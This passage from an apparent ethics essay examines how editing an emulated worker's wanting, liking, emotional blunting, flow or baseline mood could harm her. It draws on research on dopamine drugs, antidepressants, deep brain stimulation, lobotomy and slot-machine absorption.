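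Multiplication can't make a disliked task attractive. If chasing late payers has a value of −1 for the accountant, setting κ to 3 gives −3 and repels her more. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second version for cases where the pull changes sign, in which the pull equals *V* + log κ. With natural logarithms, this gives −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, so she is slightly drawn to the task. They needed this version to model rats that had learned to associate a sound with water three times as salty as the sea. When the rats were short of salt for the first time in their lives, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded to the sound as strongly as to one that signalled sugar, although the rats hadn't yet tasted salt in that state. But rats also like salt more when they are short of it, so this experiment doesn't separate wanting from liking.

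A disturbing experiment suggests that an animal can want something without liking it. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that received stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever they came across a rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Nothing suggested that they had come to like the shocks.

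### When medicine raises wanting

Doctors have already given many people drugs that raise wanting as a side effect. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, and patients often take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine at its receptors. Some then develop an impulse-control disorder, such as compulsive gambling.

In the DOMINION study, interviewers assessed 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one impulse control disorder in 13.6%. Compulsive buying affected 5.7% of patients, problem gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%. The rate of any such disorder was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study.

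Nobody assigned the patients to their drugs at random, so differences between patients could explain part of that gap. But other findings suggest the drugs contribute. Newly diagnosed patients who have not yet taken medication don't have more of these problems than healthy people, and the disorders often go away when patients stop taking the agonist. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without the disease. The risk rose with the dose of agonist in that study, but DOMINION found no such link.

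Studies that follow patients for longer give higher figures, because a single interview misses people who have recovered or have not yet developed a disorder. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* reports that about 45% of 411 patients developed a disorder within five years. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* also found a rate of about 45%, but it relied on patients' own reports and counted excessive hobbies.

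In one group of patients who had no disorder when they started an agonist, 39% developed one within four years, at a median of 23 months. If an edit's effects were similarly delayed, a short trial could easily end before the accountant became a compulsive gambler.

Most patients never develop these disorders, and an owner might be able to select resistant workers. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) links the risk to younger age at onset, personality before the illness and other psychiatric problems. Parkinson's disease itself changes the brain's reward systems, so a healthy emulation might also respond differently from these patients.

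Punding is the condition most like unwanted overtime. People with it repeat purposeless activities, such as sorting objects or taking them apart, for hours. One study found it in 1.4% of Parkinson's patients, and another found it in 14% of those on higher doses of medication. An emulated accountant with a similar condition might spend the night re-sorting invoices she had already checked. If the sorting were useful, her owner might mistake the condition for diligence.

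Some patients take far more of their dopamine medicine than their doctors prescribe. According to Robinson and Berridge, these patients want the medicine more than other patients do, but don't like it more. The amount of dopamine it released in their brains correlated with how compulsively they wanted it, not with how much they liked it.

The central claim of Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, first published in 1993, is that repeated surges of dopamine can make the wanting system permanently more sensitive, a process called sensitization. In a 2024 review of their own theory, they argue that thirty years of evidence support it, and that most researchers now accept that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting. They acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as though dopamine produced pleasure. But sensitization itself has good support, and it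 can last for years in humans. If an edit sensitized the accountant, restoring the original setting might not cure her, and her owner might have to go back to a copy saved before the edit.

### Patients with a button

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains directly. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that a young man with implanted electrodes repeatedly pressed the button that activated them, and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

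These two cases can't show how much pleasure such stimulation gives, though people often cite them as examples of irresistible pleasure. Both patients were ill, and nobody studied them under controlled conditions. Heath described his patient as euphoric, but he was not a neutral observer, since the experiment was part of an attempt to change the man's sexual orientation. Berridge has pointed out that the published reports don't quote the man saying that the stimulation felt good. It may mainly have made him want to press again. The woman reported erotic feelings mixed with anxiety. The cases do suggest that counting button presses is a poor way to measure pleasure.

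### Music and the case against a clean split

Experiments with music suggest that dopamine sometimes affects pleasure too. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave people levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* reports that levodopa strengthened people's responses to music and risperidone weakened them, and concludes that dopamine helps cause musical pleasure. *Biological principles for music and mental health* cites evidence that the nucleus accumbens responds more strongly to music that a person likes more, but this is only a correlation, and it would also be expected if people wanted to hear more of the music they liked.

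The drug experiment is harder to explain away. Perhaps much of the enjoyment of music comes from anticipating a favourite passage, so a drug that heightens anticipation also heightens the pleasure. A sip of sugar involves much less waiting. If so, some work may be more like music than like sugar. An accountant who has nearly traced a missing £40,000 may enjoy the last half-hour of the search partly because she expects to find the answer soon, and more dopamine might increase that enjoyment. It might do little to make routine invoices more enjoyable. In the research on stimulants, amphetamine also made people smile more at pleasant photographs, although it affects other chemicals besides dopamine.

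Dopamine may therefore sometimes affect human pleasure. But there is still reason for caution about editing if wanting can rise much more than liking, and the evidence that it can is strong in animals and fairly good in people.

### What an editor would have to raise

For a hedonist, the edit benefits the accountant if she enjoys her work more than whatever it replaces. Let *L* be how much she likes an hour of work after the edit, with rest still at 5. She chooses work when κ × *L* is more than 5, but she gains from choosing it only when *L* is more than 5. If κ is 3, she works whenever *L* is above about 1.7, so when *L* is between 1.7 and 5 she works constantly but would have been happier resting. If κ is 1, she works only when she likes work better than rest.

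An editor who wants to benefit her should therefore raise her liking for work and leave κ alone. She will come to want the work more as she learns that it has become more enjoyable. In an emulation, an engineer could in principle adjust a single hotspot, which no swallowed drug can do. It is unknown whether that would affect the pleasure of balancing accounts as well as that of eating sugar. Opioids also play a part in social bonds.

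The owner can't tell from the accountant's output which edit he has made. In the table, the accountant with κ at 3 and the accountant who likes work at 6 both choose work every time. Asking the first one whether she enjoys her job may not help much either, since she can truthfully say she enjoys it as much as ever, even though she is worse off because she no longer rests. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

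An emulated worker may not know what she is working for. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

A better test would be to compare how much she enjoys an hour of work and an hour of rest, and to have her plan her week where she can't see any invoices. If she plans to stop at six and then keeps working until midnight, her wanting probably exceeds both her liking and her considered desires. A desire theorist would then have to decide whether satisfying that urge benefits her.

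Raising κ increases the pull of work on an emulated worker as soon as she sees an invoice, but raising her liking improves her productivity only after she has done enough work to discover that she enjoys it. An owner who tests copies for a single day may stop before then, so his test may favour the harmful edit, raising κ.

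## Emotional blunting and personality change

An owner might want to weaken an emulated accountant's feelings as well as strengthen them. Worry about a mistake or grief for a friend can keep her from her work, so dulling such feelings might seem both kind and profitable. But the edit could cause emotional blunting, a reduction in the range or strength of all her feelings, including good ones.

### Blunted, calm, apathetic or joyless

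Suppose the accountant hears on the same morning that her sister is getting married and that a close friend is ill. If she is calm, she feels joy about the wedding and sorrow about the illness but can still think clearly. If she is emotionally blunted, neither affects her much. If she has anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, the wedding would not make her happy, although the illness might still upset her. If she is apathetic, she lacks initiative, so she might be glad about the wedding but never call her sister.

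*Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) draws similar distinctions among patients with depression. Anhedonia usually distresses people, apathy often doesn't, and reactions to blunting vary. Doctors use these terms inconsistently, and *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Ma, Cai and Wang, 2021) reports that blunting has no clinical definition or agreed cause. An owner would find it even harder to tell these conditions apart, because a blunted worker and a calm one can seem the same at work.

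For a hedonist, whether blunting harms the accountant depends on how much pleasure and suffering she had before. Suppose her week contains 30 units of pleasure and 20 of suffering, a balance of +10. If an edit halves both, her balance falls to +5 and she is worse off. If she starts with 20 units of pleasure and 30 of suffering, the same edit improves her balance from −10 to −5, so blunting would most benefit the workers whose owners treat them worst.

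### What people on antidepressants report

The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), block serotonin transporters much as methylphenidate blocks dopamine transporters. An engineer could imitate SSRIs in the same way as methylphenidate.

Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, ran an online survey in Canada, the United States and Britain. Of 669 people taking a single antidepressant, 46% reported at least mild blunting. Among those who did, 37% saw it as bad, 38% saw it as good and the rest were neutral. De las Cuevas cites two other surveys, of 1,829 and 953 users, that found rates of about 60% and 71%, but people with side effects may have been more likely to respond.

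These figures don't show that the drugs caused the blunting, because depression can also flatten feelings. The researchers asked people about the emotional effects "of your antidepressant", which invited them to blame the drug. Those who reported blunting then filled in a questionnaire about it and scored 42.8 on average, compared with 25.7 for 150 people who had recovered from depression and stopped treatment. But among blunted patients with few remaining symptoms of depression, the average was 35.1, which nearly halved the gap.

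Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because patients filled in the questionnaire only if they had already reported blunting, whereas everyone in the comparison group filled it in. This selection would produce a gap whatever caused the blunting. Two of the survey's four authors also worked for a research institute belonging to the drug company Servier.

Differences between antidepressants give some reason to suspect that the drugs cause blunting. The rate was between 43% and 56% for most of them, but only 33% for bupropion, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline rather than serotonin. But only 40 people were taking bupropion, so this difference could be due to chance. MDedge reports that half of 143 patients no longer had blunting after switching to another antidepressant, vortioxetine. They knew they had switched, which may have affected their answers.

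In Goodwin's survey, the people who most disliked their blunting tended to be more depressed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that blunting helps miserable people most. They may have lost some pleasure but kept their low mood, or depression may have made them see everything more negatively.

*Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I* (Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini, 2022) surveyed 752 patients, all of whom reported blunting. Two of its three authors worked for the drug company Lundbeck. About 34% of the patients said their antidepressant kept them from feeling pleasant emotions, 42% that it made them feel disconnected from the people around them, and 40% that it made them not care about things that should matter to them. An objective-list theorist would worry about the disconnection. The lack of caring is a problem for desire theory, since a person who stops caring about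 something has one fewer desire that can go unsatisfied.

About 39% of these patients had stopped taking their antidepressant, or considered stopping, because of its emotional side effects. An emulated accountant might not have that option. De las Cuevas notes that the same person may welcome blunting during a crisis and later find that it cuts her off from her own life. If the accountant's owner dulled her grief after a bereavement and never reversed the edit, she could still be blunted decades later.

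### A trial in healthy people

Goodwin and colleagues suggested giving antidepressants to healthy volunteers, so that depression would not confuse the results. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that did this with 66 people in Copenhagen. For about 26 days, 32 of them took 20 mg a day of escitalopram, an SSRI, and 34 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking which.

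The volunteers then took a large set of tests. The drug had no significant effect on attention, memory, mental flexibility or the ability to hold back a response. But in two tasks that involved learning from rewards, it reduced reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past rewards and penalties affect a person's choices.

A simple learning model shows what this means. Let *A* and *B* be the values that someone has learned to expect from two options, and let *s* be her reinforcement sensitivity. Then:

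chance of choosing *A* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *B*)))

Suppose the accountant has learned that checking one supplier's invoices is worth 0.8 and checking another's is worth 0.5. If *s* is 6, she checks the first supplier's invoices 86% of the time. If an engineer lowers *s* to 3, that falls to 71%. She still knows which is worth more, but the difference has less influence on her choice.

These numbers are invented, but the volunteers' results had the same pattern. Escitalopram had no detectable effect on how fast they learned from rewards or penalties. In one task, people on the drug were less likely than those on placebo to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

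Langley and colleagues think this may partly explain the blunting that patients describe. But the trial measured choices more directly than feelings. A person could respond less to rewards in a game without enjoying her life less. In the questionnaires, the only significant change was that people on the drug had more difficulty reaching orgasm. This might reflect a loss of pleasure, but the researchers say other mechanisms could explain it. The trial gives good evidence that an SSRI can change how healthy people respond to rewards, and weaker evidence that it blunts their emotions.

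### Could an editor turn down only the bad feelings?

An owner who wanted to be kind would try to reduce the accountant's distress without reducing her joy. Research on SSRIs is mixed on whether this is possible. Langley and colleagues cite an experiment in which a week on an SSRI weakened the brain's responses to both pleasant and unpleasant things, but also one in which two weeks on an antidepressant strengthened signals involved in learning from reward. In a third study, depressed patients on SSRIs learned less from negative feedback but about as well as usual from positive feedback.

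*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports a brain-scanning experiment with 64 healthy people, using the same dose and design as Langley's trial and probably many of the same volunteers. Escitalopram made them learn less from punishment. It also reduced activity in part of the parietal cortex while they played for rewards, so the drug affected more than their response to punishment.

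Deep brain stimulation is a more hopeful example. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a battery under the skin sends pulses through them. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating area 25, a small region near the base of the brain that is active when people think of something sad. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" but doesn't make them happy. Her first patient felt a sudden calm at 6 volts and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the current stopped.

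If Mayberg is right, some suffering comes from an active process that an engineer could suppress without affecting pleasure. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, by contrast, thinks the central symptom of depression is a loss of pleasure, and he stimulates the brain's reward system instead. Mayberg expects no benefit from reducing activity in area 25 in people whose lives merely aren't good enough. The same edit might remove a healthy accountant's ordinary sadness, including her sadness about a friend's illness.

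Distress also teaches people what to avoid. If the accountant learned less from punishment, she might be less upset about overlooking a fraud, but also more likely to overlook the next one.

### One setting, several effects

Surgeons often use deep brain stimulation to treat the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. They usually stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but also connects to circuits for emotion and motivation.

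*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had been receiving this stimulation for three years. It had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his judgement returned but he could no longer get out of bed. They found no setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later explained that the margin between these states had shrunk as his disease progressed.

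While he was unstimulated and able to make decisions about his treatment, his doctors asked him to choose between living in a nursing home with a clear mind and living in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move fairly well. He chose the psychiatric ward. Some philosophers have suggested that he felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is an interpretation and not based on anything he said.

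The same treatment can also affect self-control. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation.

Other patients become apathetic. Parkinson Vereniging's *Behandeling van DBS-gerelateerde apathie*, a Dutch leaflet for patients, describes a double-blind trial to compare stimulation of the upper and lower parts of the subthalamic nucleus as a treatment for apathy. If a few millimetres make a difference, an engineer who could choose individual cells might improve the accountant's work without making her apathetic.

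Nautilus describes a 33-year-old patient in Tübingen whose mood could be controlled by changing the voltage of electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. He had the electrodes to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
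| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient was ecstatic, and at 5 volts most of his anxiety returned. Someone who had seen only the results at 1 and 2 volts might have expected happiness of about 5 and anxiety of about 2 at 4 volts. An editor who assumed that doubling a change would double its effect could make a serious mistake.

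They settled on 3 volts, but the next day the patient asked to be a "little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that people need room for their mood to rise and fall so that good events can still feel good. On this view, constant bliss could also blunt emotion, because an accountant who already feels 10 out of 10 can't feel any better when her sister gets married. Nobody found out whether this would have happened to the patient, who soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

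### Does stimulation change people's personalities?

Memorable cases can make a side effect seem more common than it is. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists had come to take it for granted that deep brain stimulation (DBS) causes personality changes. They found more and more theoretical papers about changes to personality, identity and autonomy, but very few studies that had collected evidence of them. They worry that patients will refuse a useful treatment out of unfounded fear.

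The existing studies often disagree. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe one in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and got worse in another 35%. The group that ran that study found no personality change in another, which used a different questionnaire. Both studies were retrospective. Assessing patients before and after surgery, alongside similar patients without implants, would be better. The comparison group matters because Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood and personality, as Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*.

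Interviews can show how personality changes affect individuals, but not reliably how often they occur. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a few patients and relatives said the patient had become impulsive, irritable, selfish or withdrawn. One man had begun to cry at films, the opposite of blunting. Some changes passed within months, while others lasted.

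Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that claims of personality change from deep brain stimulation were exaggerated but not baseless. Gilbert's team largely accepted this in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), calling unintended changes a critical ethical concern and asking for better ways to measure them. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) still describes the ethical arguments about personality as largely speculative. It adds that a change that counts as a side effect in someone with Parkinson's may be part of recovery for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

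Gilbert's criticism is strong against claims that stimulation commonly leaves people with a different personality, but weaker against the claim that it can alter mood and self-control while it is on. In the cases from the Netherlands and Tübingen, the patient's state changed when doctors changed the stimulation setting, which is hard to explain by the slow progress of a disease.

Unlike these patients, an emulated accountant need not have Parkinson's disease, depression or any other illness, and an edit could be far more precise than an implant. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* notes that the usual stimulation settings affect a fairly large volume of tissue and change activity in distant parts of the brain. In *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, doctors traced patients' uncontrollable laughter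 to structures next to the intended target. An engineer could leave the neighbouring structures alone, though precision wouldn't help if the same cells served both movement and mood.

### Lobotomy

Lobotomy is the best-known case of doctors changing people's personalities to make them easier to look after. From the 1930s, surgeons treated severe mental illness by cutting connections between the front of the brain and the regions behind it. The neurologist Walter Freeman promoted the operation in the United States. The surgeon James Watts, who had worked with him, eventually stopped because he thought Freeman used it too freely.

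Psychiatric hospitals were overcrowded and had few effective treatments. Doctors often judged a lobotomy a success if a violent or agitated patient became quiet enough to manage or send home. Some patients probably suffered less. But many also lost initiative, emotional depth and the ability to plan, and a patient's quietness couldn't rule out these losses. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (2026) recounts that psychosurgery was also misused on prisoners and children, and that an American national commission recommended tight restrictions in 1977.

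The doctors at least claimed to be treating an illness, and relatives could see how the patient had changed. The owner of an emulated accountant might not be trying to treat her for anything, and she might have no family to notice a change. He could restore an earlier copy of her, but he would do so only if he, or someone he listened to, thought something had gone wrong.

### The capacities nobody measures

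Short trials miss slow side effects, but an owner can also miss immediate ones if they affect capacities he doesn't measure. For example, if he measures only an emulated accountant's accuracy, he will keep an edit that makes her indifferent to her friends as long as her work stays accurate.

Suppose a person has 40 separate capacities, and each edit has a 5% chance of damaging any one of them. An owner who tests four will find damage in about 19% of edits and reject those. Of the edits he keeps, about 84% will have damaged at least one of the other 36, since 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84. Real capacities aren't independent, so damage to one may show up in tests of another, but four tests would still miss much of the damage.

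More tests would help if they were the right ones. Langley's volunteers did about a dozen, but in one of the learning tasks, the usual error counts showed no difference between the drug and the placebo. The researchers found the effect in that task only when they fitted a mathematical model to individual choices. Research on deep brain stimulation has had a similar gap. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, writes that researchers published numerous papers on how stimulation affects thinking, but were more hesitant to explore its psychiatric effects.

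An owner who cared about blunting could test for it directly by giving the edited accountant and an unedited copy the same good and bad news, then comparing how each feels and acts in response. But a long trial would be expensive, and the results might never affect the invoices.

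## Permanent flow and raised mood

Some edits might make an emulated accountant both happier and more productive. An engineer could try to keep her in flow, a state in which she is absorbed in a task whose difficulty matches her skill and is barely aware of herself or of time. Or he could raise her usual mood but leave its ups and downs. Either edit might produce the joyful eagerness that Bostrom thought could be the best state for work.

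### What flow is

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi named flow in the 1970s after interviewing artists, athletes, scientists and others about their best experiences. Van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2021) explain in *The Neuroscience of the Flow State* that a person in flow faces a challenge that matches her skill, gives it her full attention and hardly thinks about herself. She gets bored if the task is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard. Afterwards, people tend to remember having clear goals, feeling in control and losing track of time. Moneta adds in *Applications of flow to work* that the activity gives clear feedback and seems worth doing for its own sake. People needn't experience all of these at once, according to *The Man Who Found the Flow* in Lion's Roar.

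Flow is different from pleasure, concentration and compulsion. An accountant lying in a hot bath feels pleasure but isn't in flow, because nothing challenges her. If she concentrates fully on a tax return while dreading a mistake, she is too worried about herself to be in flow. If she compulsively re-sorts invoices she has already checked, she isn't in flow either, because the task takes no skill and may give her no enjoyment.

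### Flow at work

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 working adults for a week and asked them at random moments about their experiences. They counted people as in flow when both the challenge and their skills were high. The great majority of flow moments came at work. Being in flow made more difference to most aspects of people's experience than whether they were working. The exception was motivation, which was lower at work than in leisure regardless of how good the experience was.

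The high rate of flow at work follows partly from how flow is defined. Jobs involve difficult tasks and watching television doesn't, so a measure based on challenge will show more flow at work even among people who love television. But some leisure is challenging too, and *Finding Flow* reports flow in activities such as gardening and cooking, though very rarely in passive leisure.

These people seemed less drawn to work than their experience of it would justify, which is the opposite of what raised wanting would produce. Perhaps they underestimated how much they enjoyed work, or cared about choosing how to spend their time. A hedonist would look at how the hours felt, but a desire theorist would still have to count the preference for leisure, even though work had its good moments.

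### What happens in the brain

One theory connects flow with the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline. These cells release noradrenaline at a steady background level and also in short bursts in response to events. When the background level is low, the bursts are weak and people feel tired or bored. At a medium level, the cells respond strongly to whatever matters for the task, and people become engaged. When the level is high, the cells respond to almost anything, so people get distracted and look for something better to do.

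Van der Linden and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilzenrat and colleagues that fits this account. Participants answered questions that became harder but paid more, and they could press a button to return to easy questions that paid less. The researchers measured participants' pupil size, a rough indicator of noradrenaline activity. Wide pupils between questions and weaker pupil responses to the questions predicted when participants would press the button.

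An engineer might therefore try to hold the accountant's background noradrenaline at the medium level. But changes in noradrenaline seem to help people decide when a task is no longer worth the effort. If her level never rose, she might carry on for weeks with an audit that had become hopeless.

The theory is plausible but not well tested. As of 2021, van der Linden and colleagues knew of no published study that directly tested the link with flow. In one study of people using Facebook, pupils were wider when tasks overloaded people than when people were in flow, as the theory predicts. Pupils were also wider during relaxation than in flow, which is harder to explain. *Changes in pupil dilation and P300 amplitude* (2023) examines pupils and brain waves and claims only that the locus coeruleus may be involved.

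Brain scans show more activity in regions for control, attention and reward when tasks match people's ability than when they are too easy or too hard, according to *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (2026). Activity in a control region and a reward region also rises and falls together more closely during matched tasks. Other scans show that the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself, is less active during flow. *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network* (2026) links flow to closer coordination between this network and the regions that control attention. Both findings can be true because a region can be less active than usual and still coordinate closely with others.

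None of this gives an engineer a single number to change, but researchers can already induce flow fairly reliably in the laboratory by adjusting the difficulty of a task. An owner could therefore get some of the benefit without an edit by giving the accountant work of the right difficulty. Exercise can also induce flow, although *Physical exercise induces mental flow related to catecholamine levels* (2023) found this effect in men only when they weren't competing.

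### Could flow last?

People in flow get better at what they are doing, which eventually makes it too easy to keep them in flow. Suppose the accountant stays in flow only while the difficulty of her invoices is at least 90% of her skill. If difficulty and skill start out equal and her skill grows by 2% a month, she will drop out of flow during the sixth month, because 1 / 1.02⁶ is about 0.89. Her owner would need to find harder invoices, which are in limited supply at most businesses.

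He could avoid this by restarting the accountant from the same saved state, so that she never improved. Or an engineer could edit her sense of difficulty so that easy invoices always felt like a challenge she could just meet. A hedonist wouldn't mind either solution if the enjoyment was real. But people may value flow partly because it makes them better at something, and an objective-list theorist would say the accountant had lost the chance to improve.

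Flow also depends on caring about the result. If an emulated worker couldn't fail, or didn't care whether she failed, she would have little reason to pay attention to feedback. An edit that removed all worry about mistakes could therefore make an edit for flow less effective.

Permanent flow would also take away the time an emulated worker needs to judge her life. While she is absorbed, she isn't asking herself whether she is happy or should change jobs. People often appreciate flow most when they look back on it. If she never came out of it, she would miss that satisfaction and the chance to notice, for example, that she hadn't spoken to her sister for a year.

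### Slot machines

Absorption can also be part of a life that is going badly. Some gamblers describe a slot-machine "zone", which *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (2021) compares to a trance. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues call this state dark flow. They recruited regular players at a Canadian casino, who made 250 spins on each of two versions of a game. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both versions were set to return 92.4% of the money bet.

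In one version, players bet on a single line of symbols and lost everything they had bet on 237 of the 250 spins. In the other, they bet on 20 lines and lost everything on only 168. The machine played celebratory sounds and animations on the other 82 spins, but on 49 of those it paid back less than the player had bet. Players pressed the button about as hard after these disguised losses as after small wins, which suggests that they reacted to the losses as wins. About 76% of the 136 players in the final sample preferred the 20-line version.

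The players also rated their absorption by responding to statements such as "I lost track of time". In the 20-line game, people with more serious gambling problems reported much more absorption (a correlation of 0.57) but not significantly more enjoyment (0.09). Players with more symptoms of depression were also more absorbed. Dixon and colleagues suggest that some people play to escape brooding about their troubles. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from correlations whether depression leads to absorption or gambling makes people depressed.

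Slot machines take no skill, so dark flow lacks the match between skill and challenge that is central to Csikszentmihalyi's account. The questionnaire measured only absorption. Even so, Csikszentmihalyi warned that flow itself can be addictive, and that people who keep seeking it may become "unwilling to cope with the ambiguities of life".

An owner could make the accountant's work absorbing in the way a slot machine is, by rewarding her with lights and music for every invoice, including the ones she got wrong. If her life outside work was bleak, the absorption might be a relief, and a hedonist should count that as a benefit. But a better life outside work would probably help her more, and her owner wouldn't learn that she needed one by asking how she felt while working.

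### The Focused

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the villains use a brain infection to turn captives into Focused specialists, who care about almost nothing except one subject. A Focused translator does brilliant work on an alien language but barely notices the man who loves her. Her case is harder than the slot-machine player's because she has great skill, a worthy challenge and real results, so she may well meet the conditions for flow even though she is a slave.

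The psychologist Robert Vallerand's distinction between harmonious and obsessive passion helps explain what is wrong besides the slavery. Someone with a harmonious passion loves an activity, chooses when to do it and fits it in with the rest of her life. Someone with an obsessive passion also loves the activity, but feels driven to do it even when it conflicts with other things she values. In one of his studies, keen cyclists who kept riding through the icy Quebec winter scored higher for obsessive passion than those who stopped.

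The Focused translator resembles the obsessive type, except that she may feel no conflict because she has lost interest in everything else. An objective-list theorist would therefore consider her worse off than the obsessive type, though a hedonist would not. A desire theorist would find her welfare hard to judge, because the infection satisfied her desires partly by removing most of them.

An emulated accountant with either kind of passion could be in flow all day, so her absorption wouldn't show which kind she had. Interrupting her would be a better test. If her sister phones with bad news, an accountant with a harmonious passion can put the invoices away and listen, while one with an obsessive passion may stay on the phone but keep thinking about the invoices. Her owner might prefer an obsessive accountant because she would work longer hours.

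### Raising the baseline

An engineer could raise the accountant's mood throughout her life instead of making her work more absorbing. The philosopher David Pearce described this kind of change in 2008, in BLTC's *Superhappiness*. He proposes raising the whole scale of mood rather than giving people constant bliss, so that good events still feel better than bad ones and people keep most of their existing preferences.

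Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is neutral, an hour of invoices feels like 1 to the accountant, an hour with friends feels like 4, and news of a friend's illness feels like −6. If an engineer adds 7 to every score, these become 8, 11 and 1, and she still prefers her friends to the invoices by 3 points. In the learning model used for the escitalopram trial, choices depend only on the difference between two options, so she would see her friends as often as before.

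This works only if she can feel the higher levels. If her feelings can't go above 10, an hour with friends will feel like 10 rather than 11, and her preference will shrink to 2 points. With a reinforcement sensitivity of 1, her chance of choosing her friends falls from 95% to 88%. Pearce thinks future engineers could widen the range of feelings, but nobody knows how to do this in a brain. A wider range also wouldn't help with decisions that depend on feeling bad, such as leaving a task only when boredom makes it unpleasant.

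The edit would also change grief. Pearce says he would want his death to reduce his friends' well-being, but not to make them suffer. The accountant's response to her friend's illness fits this description, since her mood drops sharply but stays just above neutral. She could still notice that something was wrong and go to help. But some people would find it disturbing that such news no longer hurt her.

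Pearce admits that raising mood could go wrong. Antidepressants can make some people manic, which causes them to lose their critical judgement. Lifelong serenity might make a whole civilisation stagnate. He considers using dopamine to encourage curiosity instead, but warns that this also has risks. He also discusses the concern that low mood helps to keep social animals submissive, so happier people might be harder to govern. An owner who wants docile workers might therefore have a reason not to raise their mood.

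Pearce suggests that people could one day get "richly flavoured bliss from studying sixteen hours a day". He imagines them choosing which activities to make rewarding, based on what they consider worthwhile. An emulation's owner could use the same method to make it feel bliss while processing invoices for sixteen hours a day. Pearce was writing about changing living brains, though, and he doubts that emulations would feel anything.

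### A woman with little pain or fear

The nearest human example of a raised baseline mood is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) reports that doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that is usually very painful. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The researchers describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

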